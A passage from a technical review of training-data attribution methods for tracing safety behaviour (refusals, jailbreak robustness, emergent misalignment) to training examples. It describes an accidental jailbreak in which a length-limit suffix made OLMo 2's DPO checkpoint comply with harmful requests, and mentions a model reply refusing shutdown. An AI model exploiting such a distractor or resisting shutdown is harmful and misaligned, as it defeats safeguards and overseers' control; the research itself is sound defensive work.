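EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, so two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices determine the whole block. EK-FAC keeps the directions K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each again from data, which partly corrects for the independence assumption.

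Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, compared several methods on a small language model, using a slow but more exact solver as the reference. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for the plain dot product of gradients. After about 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC scored 500 candidates for a query in under four seconds, while LiSSA took an hour and a quarter. These correlations measure how well each method solves the equation, but not whether the solution predicts what retraining would do.

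### Scores for SFT, reward models and DPO

The derivation doesn't assume a particular loss, so researchers can adapt it to each training stage by substituting that stage's loss. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) did this for a complete RLHF pipeline. They trained three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-7B on about 100,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses with SFT, then trained one copy of each with DPO and another with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

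The training improved only one of the five behaviors measured, recognizing immoral actions. The models missed 56.8% of these actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Averaged over the models and both algorithms, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, leaks of private information rose by 12% and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25%, while toxicity hardly changed. Most of the increase in stereotyping appeared during SFT, whereas most of the increase in privacy leaks came afterwards.

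To trace these changes to the data, they put each stage's own loss into the influence formula. For SFT they averaged the usual loss over the tokens of the chosen response, so that long responses don't dominate, and for DPO they used the loss of a single pair. For the reward model $r_\phi$, the loss on a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ is

$$\ell_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big( r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) \big)$$

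The rejected response plays no part in the SFT score, but it does in the other two. The gradient of the DPO loss, where $m(y)$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of DPO, shows how:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big( -\beta\, ( m(y_w) - m(y_l) ) \big) \big[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

A DPO score therefore applies to a pair of responses, and is the sum of a part for making the refusal more likely and a part for making the harmful response less likely. A researcher could report the two parts separately. The factor that multiplies both parts shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so a pair that changed the model a lot early in training can have a tiny gradient, and therefore a low score, by the end.

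Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju computed influence scores for the reward model instead of the language model when they studied PPO, because PPO doesn't train the language model on a fixed set of responses. The scores estimate how each human comparison affected the reward given to the language model's answers.

They calculated the scores with DataInf, an approximation that takes little compute and is designed for fine-tuning that changes few parameters. Their models were fully fine-tuned, so they first converted them into a suitable form. For each training stage, they paired the model's answers from before and after the stage and measured that stage's loss on the pairs. They then divided every score by the largest score in the run and averaged the results. For privacy leaks in Pythia-6.9B, the average was 0.040 for SFT, 0.088 for the reward model and 0.124 for DPO, which fits the benchmark results.

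This agreement, which Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju take as support for the method, is weak evidence for it. Each stage has a different loss, $f$ and largest score, so 0.124 for DPO and 0.040 for SFT are not on a common scale. The researchers also picked out some training pairs that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched their intuition. In one pair, the question was how to steal an identity, and one of the responses recommended malware. To confirm that such pairs caused the changes, they would have had to retrain without them.

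### When the model writes its own training data

An influence score computed on the reward model leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. A human comparison may raise the reward for polite refusals, but this affects the language model only if it produces such refusals during training. Once an update makes them more likely, the model writes more of them in the next round and learns from those too.

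*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of one sampled response as the change in the final model if that response were removed from one update and the rest of training were rerun. It splits this change into an optimization effect, which arises because every later update starts from slightly different parameters, and a sampling effect, which arises because the altered model generates different responses from then on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that the altered future data is part of the quantity being estimated, not just noise. The earlier *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoided the problem by scoring responses within a single round, when the data is fixed.

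Looking at a single round can be misleading. In a simulated moon-landing task, Liu and colleagues found actions that seemed harmful in the short term but improved the final result. Their estimator follows the effect through later updates. On two simulated robots, they compared its scores with the results of retraining without subsets of the data. The rank correlations were about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a gradient similarity method. Including the sampling effect changed these figures by no more than 0.001. However, the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, so differences in sampling had little time to build up. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes important.

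They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, and dropped the responses with the worst scores. Toxicity fell more than three times as fast as with standard training. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not that they accurately predict the effect of each response. Neither this method nor the reward-model scores trace the effect of a human comparison through the reward model and reinforcement learning to a refusal by the finished model.

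### Following influence from pretraining to fine-tuned behavior

The refusal rates of base models suggest that some refusals may come from pretraining. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models. One of their queries was a reply in which an assistant refused to be shut down. A fine-tuned model had written the reply, but they computed influence on the pretrained model, so the scores don't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

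Bao and colleagues connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters $\theta_{\text{pt}}$. They describe the fine-tuned parameters as

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \|\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull toward the starting point. At this minimum, $\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta_{\text{ft}}) + \alpha(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pt}}) = 0$. Extra weight on a pretraining example moves $\theta_{\text{pt}}$, and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ has to move with it to keep the equation true:

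$$(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)\, \frac{d\theta_{\text{ft}}}{d\epsilon} = \alpha\, \frac{d\theta_{\text{pt}}}{d\epsilon}$$

Inserting the earlier result for $d\theta_{\text{pt}}/d\epsilon$ gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\alpha\, \nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{\text{pt}}(z, \theta_{\text{pt}})$$

Bao and colleagues omit the constant $-\alpha$, which affects the sign and scale of the scores but not their relative size. In the formula, the effect of the pretraining example depends on the curvature of the loss in both stages. Where the fine-tuning loss curves steeply, fine-tuning largely determines the parameters, and little of the pretraining influence remains.

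Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so the approach depends on whether the parameters stay close to their pretrained values anyway. In two pairs of models, fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. To test the method, the researchers searched for sentences that state the facts behind a fine-tuned model's answers. With very low damping, the two-stage score found these sentences more often than the one-stage score, gradient similarity or a word-matching search. With a damping of $10^{-4}$, the advantage nearly disappeared, because strong damping outweighs the curvature and reduces both scores to gradient similarity.

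One of their examples shows that a document can have high influence on an answer it contradicts. The fine-tuned model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence on that answer explains that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from Kyoto. Similarly, a pretraining document with high influence on a refusal need not contain a refusal or an argument for one. Bao and colleagues tested the method only on factual answers, so how well it works for refusals is unknown.

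### What the score estimates in a real network

Influence estimates match retraining closely for simple models with a single minimum, but often don't for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed one example at a time from a set of handwritten digits, retrained five kinds of network from scratch and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

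Most of the mismatch had three causes:

- Retraining begins again from the initial parameters and may end at a different minimum, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones.
- Damping holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Training normally stops before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if the data stays the same.

Errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the matrix were much smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the finished parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

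$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which penalizes any change in the model's prediction on training input $i$. For the losses used with language models, this amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the original data. For the same five networks, the influence estimate had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF.

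For a refusal example, the score estimates the effect of pushing the finished model slightly away from that refusal while holding its other predictions nearly constant. This is closer to slightly unlearning the refusal than to training a model without it from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local measure to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If safe behavior depends on such a reorganization, the examples that triggered it may not stand out in the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the alternative.

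#### Randomness in training

Retraining is also an unstable reference. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that the same dataset can yield different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. They propose estimating how an example changes the distribution of results over many runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the training data was enough to considerably change the scores from influence functions and two related methods. When one refusal among thousands has a small effect, any change seen in a single retraining run without it may be due more to the order of the examples than to the missing refusal.

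#### Groups of examples

Safety questions are usually about groups of examples, such as all the refusals in a dataset, and the simplest estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. With the four numbers, this estimate is too small, and it gets worse as the group grows. Removing one zero raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.33, and the influence estimate of +0.0625 is three quarters of the actual change. Removing two zeros raises the mean to 0.5, and removing all three raises it to 1, but the summed estimates are only half and a quarter of those changes.

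Bae and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a neural network, where the error of the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore formulates the PBRF for a whole group and judges group estimates against its nonlinear solution. Another approach, called datamodels, is to retrain on many random subsets and fit a simple function to the results.

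#### The path of training

Some methods follow the training run instead of relying on the final parameters. They take the gradient of an example at the step where the model learned from it and carry its effect forward through each later update. These methods don't need to assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but they must reproduce the updates correctly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, although developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step.

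They compared the estimates with the effect of removing an example from one update and replaying the rest of the run. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions at the lowest learning rate they tried, using the correct optimizer raised the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.67. For GPT-2 at its lowest rate, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. Higher learning rates made the estimates worse even with the correct optimizer, and Llama's correlation fell to 0.28 at the highest rate. Errors also accumulated over the steps between an example and the end of training, so scores for early examples were less reliable. An example's influence thus depends on the optimizer and the learning rate as well as on the data and the loss, and a comparison of SFT with DPO has to account for those settings.

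### Whether high scores find the right examples

Even an imperfect estimate could be useful if it ranked the responsible examples near the top. An early test on safety data was discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. With 230 harmless examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.24% to about 90%. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left it below 1%, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible for the rise.

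The researchers then checked whether the highest-scoring example for each harmful answer was one of the 20. Three influence methods succeeded 92.5% to 95% of the time when half of the data was harmful, but 0.1% to 7.3% of the time when 8% was harmful. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the two texts, stayed near 98% throughout.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, damping may reduce the inverse Hessian to little more than a constant, so that only gradient similarity remains. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful fine-tuning destroyed the refusals. This third argument is weaker than it looks, because two changes of equal length can point in different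 directions, and the factor $\nabla f$ in the formula takes direction into account. The tests also did not include EK-FAC. They still show that influence scores that take little compute can miss the cause of unsafe behavior when that cause is a small part of the data, as it usually is.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence with a certain property and trained again. If the second model lacked an ability the first had, the removed sentences were its likely source, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. They tested four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and a collection of facts.

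Removing the sentences had a large effect on some grammar. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The effect on facts was small. Even among facts with enough support in the data, the share the models had learned fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for a general collection of texts and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The models evidently learned many facts from sentences that the filter had left in.

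The researchers tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on the cases where the ability had disappeared. They ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version of a test sentence and on an incorrect one. The share of the top ten sentences that had the removed property, for the best method in each case, was:

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" and similar phrases | up to 86% |
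| Word order in certain questions | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, general texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. An ordinary word-matching search found the "himself" sentences every time and matched the best influence method on question word order, but it did worse on everything else.

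Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun but may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The results come from small models with one architecture and one training run per setting. If they carry over to safety training, influence scores may make it easier to trace the source of a stock refusal phrase than of a model's judgment about which requests are harmful, since many different examples could teach that judgment.

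Sindlinger and colleagues also found that for two of the grammatical patterns, the scores for the correct sentence were not enough on their own and had to be compared with the scores for the incorrect one. For refusals, the equivalent is to subtract an example's influence on a compliant answer from its influence on the refusal. Otherwise the highest-scoring examples may merely share the topic of the request.

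The choice of method also affects which examples score highest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. The methods drew on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on the scores. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and their agreement depended on the task but was similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the different kinds of method capture distinct notions of influence that only partly overlap. Two studies could therefore trace the same refusals to different examples even if both calculated the scores correctly.

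## Datamodels: predicting behavior from the choice of training set

Unlike an influence score, a datamodel is based on actual retraining with large parts of the data missing. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the method for image classifiers. The researcher picks a training set, a training procedure and a behavior to predict, and then:

1. draws a random subset containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the examples
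2. trains a new model on that subset
3. measures the behavior
4. repeats this many times and fits a simple function that predicts the measurement from which examples were present.

The function is usually linear. For a subset $S$, the prediction is

$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

and the weights come from a regression over $m$ retrained models:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big( g(S_j) - f(S_j) \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

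Here $f(S_j)$ is the measured behavior of the model trained on subset $S_j$. The last term pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one behavior depends on few examples. The weight $w_i$ estimates the average change in the behavior from adding example $i$ to a random subset of the others.

The regression uses only the measured values of $f$, so $f$ doesn't have to be differentiable and can be the attack success rate (ASR) itself, which influence functions cannot use. Ilyas and colleagues advise against yes-or-no outcomes because they suit this kind of regression poorly and discard information about confidence, but an ASR over hundreds of prompts is close to continuous. Each run has its own random seed, so a datamodel describes what the training procedure does on average, not how one model came about.

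Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of a collection of 50,000 small images. On new random halves, a linear function's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results. When the researchers deliberately chose which images to remove, the correlation was 0.96. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made the classifier mislabel the test image. Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for why a linear function works so well.

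### Redundant examples and the subset fraction

Suppose a dataset contains two groups of refusals, A and B, and either group is enough to make the model refuse. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the corresponding group is present and 0 when it is absent. The refusal rate is then $a + b - ab$. Removing only one group doesn't change this rate. Leave-one-out, which compares the full dataset with the dataset minus one group, therefore gives both groups a score of zero, even though the model stops refusing when both are missing.

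If each group is present half the time, a linear datamodel instead gives A and B weights of 0.5 each, because adding either group raises the refusal rate by 1 when the other is absent and by 0 when it is present. The average refusal rate over the four equally likely combinations is 0.75, so the intercept is 0.25. More generally, if each group is present with probability $p$, the weights are $1 - p$ and the intercept is $p^2$.

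| Groups present | Actual refusal rate | Predicted, $p = 0.5$ | Predicted, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

At $p = 0.5$, every prediction is off by 0.25, and one is an impossible refusal rate of 1.25, though the weights still show that both groups matter. At $p = 0.9$, the predictions are good when at least one group remains but very poor when both are gone, which happens in only 1% of the subsets. Adding the product $ab$ to the regression removes the error in both cases.

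Ilyas and colleagues describe the same trade-off for images. If the training set has many pictures of planes against a blue sky, a large random subset always includes some, so no single picture gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes contain none of these pictures, and the regression then spreads the group's effect over its members. For an unusual image that depends on two or three training pictures, larger subsets work better.

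Redundancy is harder to detect when the researcher samples examples individually rather than in whole groups. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 refusals, any 300 are enough to make the model refuse. A random half of the training set contains about 5,000 of them and practically never fewer than 4,700. Every retrained model therefore refuses, and because the outcome doesn't vary, the regression gives every example a weight close to zero. The refusal rate would start to vary only if the subsets were around 3% of the training set.

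Safety data may well be this redundant. Kim and Kim checked 256 examples from the dataset they used in their experiments and found that most of the refusals had the same structure, a refusal followed by a reason. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) warns that models trained on its DPO data could overfit to a refusal formula that all the preferred responses share. Similar wording doesn't prove that the examples are interchangeable, but there is more direct evidence of redundancy in harmful data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. When models were trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, removing a random 20% barely changed the result. Training on only a random 5%, or about 300 examples, produced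 slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

### Testing the predictions

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, propose a test for any method that gives each training example a score $\tau_i$. The researcher draws new random subsets, retrains on each and compares the measured behavior with the sum of the scores of the examples present:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(S_j) \big\}_{j=1}^{m}, \; \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \Big\}_{j=1}^{m} \Big)$$

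This is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, so a score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in the correct order, and 0 means its ranking was uncorrelated with the real one. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to calculate it.

The LDS measures only how well the predictions are ordered, so it can be high even when the errors are large. In the example with groups A and B, the datamodel fitted at $p = 0.5$ has an LDS of 0.82 over the four combinations, even though every prediction is off by 0.25. A developer who wants to know the ASR after dropping a data source also needs the size of the errors. Because the test subsets are random, the LDS is also weak evidence of how well the datamodel predicts the effect of deliberate removals, such as deleting every refusal about weapons.

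### TRAK and MAGIC

Datamodels can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. TRAK aims at the same predictions with a handful. It treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, so that each training example is represented by its gradient, and compresses the gradients with a random projection. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which statisticians have a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. For one trained model, the scores are

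$$\tau = \phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q$$

where $\phi$ is the compressed gradient of the behavior and the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of the training examples. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for example $i$. TRAK averages these quantities over several models trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. On image and text classification, it predicted retraining about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

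Training on random subsets is partly meant to help with duplicated data, but TRAK can still fail when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents stating a fact at the top. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. For EK-FAC, it fell from 70% to 45%. They trace part of the problem to the factor $1 - p$, which shrinks the gradient of any token that the model already predicts confidently. Dropping this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. They didn't test refusals, but a safety-trained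 model predicts stock refusals with near certainty, so the same changes might help there.

Like other methods that follow the path of training, MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works through every update of the run, but it calculates the exact derivative of the outcome with respect to each example's weight. It also fixes the random seed, so it predicts how one specific run would have turned out. When a random 1% of the data was left out of Gemma-2B's instruction fine-tuning, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

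Predictions become less accurate as more training data is removed, at a rate that depends on the setting. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 for an image classifier with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

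One MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it covers one outcome. That outcome can be an average over hundreds of jailbreak prompts, but it has to be differentiable, such as the log-probability of a refusal. Scoring prompts individually normally requires one calculation per prompt. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues need fewer calculations because they measure mixtures of prompts and reconstruct the individual scores, but the scores are considerably less accurate. With 100 calculations for 500 test passages, the LDS for the language model was 0.55.

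Even an exact derivative doesn't solve the redundancy problem. If A and B are each sufficient for refusal, giving A slightly less weight changes nothing, and the same is true of B, so MAGIC would score both groups at zero. Those scores are correct for small removals but would mislead anyone planning to drop both groups.

### What a datamodel of jailbreak robustness would cost

No published study appears to have fitted a datamodel to refusals, jailbreaks or misalignment. The closest studies score training examples using gradients, then check the scores by retraining. Paulo and colleagues did this for bad advice, using 12 training runs per filtered dataset, and *Concept Influence* (2026) did it for several other kinds of harmful data. These experiments show whether high-scoring examples matter more than low-scoring ones, but they don't fit a function that predicts the outcome for any subset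 of the training data. Paulo and colleagues note that their scores cannot reveal interactions between types of examples.

A rough estimate suggests that the obstacle is statistical noise more than the price of a single run. Take a 7-billion-parameter model and 5,900 fine-tuning examples, as in the bad-advice experiments, and assume the following:

- Examples average 400 tokens, and training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about $10^{17}$ in total. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second needs about four minutes.
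- Loading the model, answering 1,500 jailbreak prompts and judging the answers bring each run to 15 minutes, at $2 per GPU-hour.
- The ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, even when the data is equally good.
- The whole dataset changes the ASR by 50 points.

When each example or group appears in half of the runs, the standard error of a weight is roughly $2 \times 3 / \sqrt{m}$ points.

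| Design | Runs | Cost | Average effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples, six runs per example | 35,400 | $18,000 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Single examples, more precise | 2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 20 groups of examples | 400 | $200 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Ilyas and colleagues used a ratio of six training runs per example for images. Here, that ratio would leave the error about four times as large as the average effect, although it could still identify a few examples with unusually large effects. Estimating the effects of groups of examples would require fewer runs. The same runs can also be used to study other outcomes, such as over-refusal, with more testing.

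The estimate is for a small fine-tuning run. OLMo 3 Think's SFT data has about 385 times as many prompts. Even with 400 tokens per example, 400 runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, and responses that include long reasoning would multiply that figure.

One drawback of grouping is that a weight for a whole source doesn't show which of its examples matter, or whether their content or their style is responsible. Groups that differ in one respect, such as refusals of the same prompts with and without a reason, would be more informative. The groups also have to be large enough to include most of the redundant examples, or the weights will again be close to zero.

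### Using small models as stand-ins

Fitting the datamodel to small models could save more computation, if data affects small and large models in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten data mixtures and comparing how the choice of mixture changed the loss on six test sets. The ranking of mixtures by loss was generally similar for the largest models and for models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computation to train. This held even on tasks where the small models answered no better than chance. The agreement was weaker for models with 40 million parameters on two sets of factual questions.

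For image classifiers, they also used TRAK to estimate datamodel weights from small networks and tested those weights on the largest network. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the networks used for the estimate were a thousand times smaller. Small networks were therefore nearly as useful as large ones for estimating the weights, but both scores are low, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are good.

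The evidence on misalignment is less encouraging. Paulo and colleagues calculated scores for the same bad advice with models from three families, ranging from about 1 to 14 billion parameters. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's training data with other models' scores changed its misalignment less than filtering with its own scores. Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more than scores from models in different families.

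The two results may be compatible. Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole data sources by their effect on loss, while Paulo and colleagues ranked individual examples within a uniform set, where real differences are small and errors in the scores matter more. The effects of large groups may therefore carry over between model sizes better than the effects of single examples. For jailbreak robustness, it would take a few dozen runs on the 7-billion-parameter model to check that the groups rank in the same order as they do on the small models.

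### Adding the objective to the regression

An ordinary datamodel holds the training procedure constant, so the objective's effect disappears into the intercept and the weights. Ilyas and colleagues point out that weights from different training methods are comparable as long as the set of examples is the same. A researcher could therefore fit one datamodel to SFT runs and another to DPO runs, or put both objectives into one regression:

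$$\text{ASR} = w_0 + \sum_g w_g\, a_g + c\, o + \sum_g d_g\, a_g\, o + \text{noise}$$

Here $a_g$ is $+\tfrac12$ if group $g$ is present and $-\tfrac12$ if it is absent, and $o$ is $+\tfrac12$ for DPO and $-\tfrac12$ for SFT. With this coding, $w_g$ is the effect of the group averaged over both objectives, $c$ is the average effect of switching from SFT to DPO, and $d_g$ is the interaction, or how much more the group raises the ASR under DPO than under SFT. For the invented two-by-two table, with data B coded as $+\tfrac12$ and data A as $-\tfrac12$, the regression gives the earlier values of −16, −6 and 8.

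A datamodel fitted only to SFT runs estimates $w_g - d_g/2$ for each group. Adding more SFT runs cannot separate the two terms or provide any information about $c$.

The interaction takes the most runs to measure. It is the difference between two weights, each estimated from half of the runs, so its standard error is twice that of $w_g$. Under the assumptions above, 400 runs would give a standard error of 0.6 points, and reducing it to 0.3 would take 1,600. DPO runs also take more compute than SFT runs on the same prompts, and the two methods still differ in that only DPO uses the rejected responses.

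The same design extends to RLHF. The researcher would drop groups of human comparisons, refit the reward model, rerun the reinforcement learning and measure the ASR. Unlike the influence methods, this would capture the whole path from a comparison to a refusal, but each data point would require a complete RLHF run.

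## Tracing unsafe behavior to training examples

Retraining a model without the suspect examples is the most direct test of an attribution score. Since 2025, several groups have run this test on safety failures. They ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the failure, removed or altered the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model.

### A failure that appeared during DPO

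Most such tests use data that researchers have deliberately poisoned. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports a failure that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. OLMo 2's developers published checkpoints from before DPO (the SFT checkpoint) and after it. Both checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

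Xiao and Aranguri call the added instruction a distractor. They collected 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots, sampled 100 answers to each and had GPT-5-mini grade them. The share of harmful answers rose sharply between the two checkpoints, and rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter version. A length limit doesn't make a request less harmful, so the distractor works like an accidental jailbreak, and resistance to jailbreaks is the kind of robustness this report examines.

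The DPO stage introduced new data and a new objective together, so comparing the checkpoints cannot show which was responsible. Xiao and Aranguri therefore kept DPO and changed its dataset of about 378,000 preference pairs.

### How the probe ranks the pairs

To decide which pairs to change, they built a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for a behavior:

1. Grok 4, a model from xAI, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers attached one to three distractors to each.
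2. Both checkpoints answered every request 100 times with the distractors and 100 times without. The researchers kept the 150 requests that showed the failure cleanly, meaning that only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only when a distractor was present.
3. For each of these requests, they ran the DPO checkpoint's answer and the SFT checkpoint's answer through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe.
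4. They did the same for the accepted and rejected responses of every training pair.
5. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the probe.

If $h(x, y)$ is the average activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probe $v$ and the score $s_i$ of training pair $i$ are

$$v = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{j=1}^{150} \big[ h(x_j, y_j^{\text{DPO}}) - h(x_j, y_j^{\text{SFT}}) \big], \qquad s_i = \cos\big( v,\; h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i}) \big)$$

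A high score means that the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the harmful answers differ from the refusals. To check that the direction represented the failure, the researchers added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while the model answered. The model then gave many more harmful answers to requests with a distractor, but hardly any more to requests without one.

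The score doesn't include the DPO loss, so a pair would rank just as high if the developer planned to train with another preference loss. The ranking therefore only identifies pairs that resemble the failure. The evidence that these pairs caused the failure under DPO comes from retraining.

### What retraining showed

The five highest-ranked pairs all concern crude, sexual or mocking humor, such as a poem ridiculing a public figure's appearance. In each pair, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Each retraining run started from the SFT checkpoint and used DPO:

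| Change to the training pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

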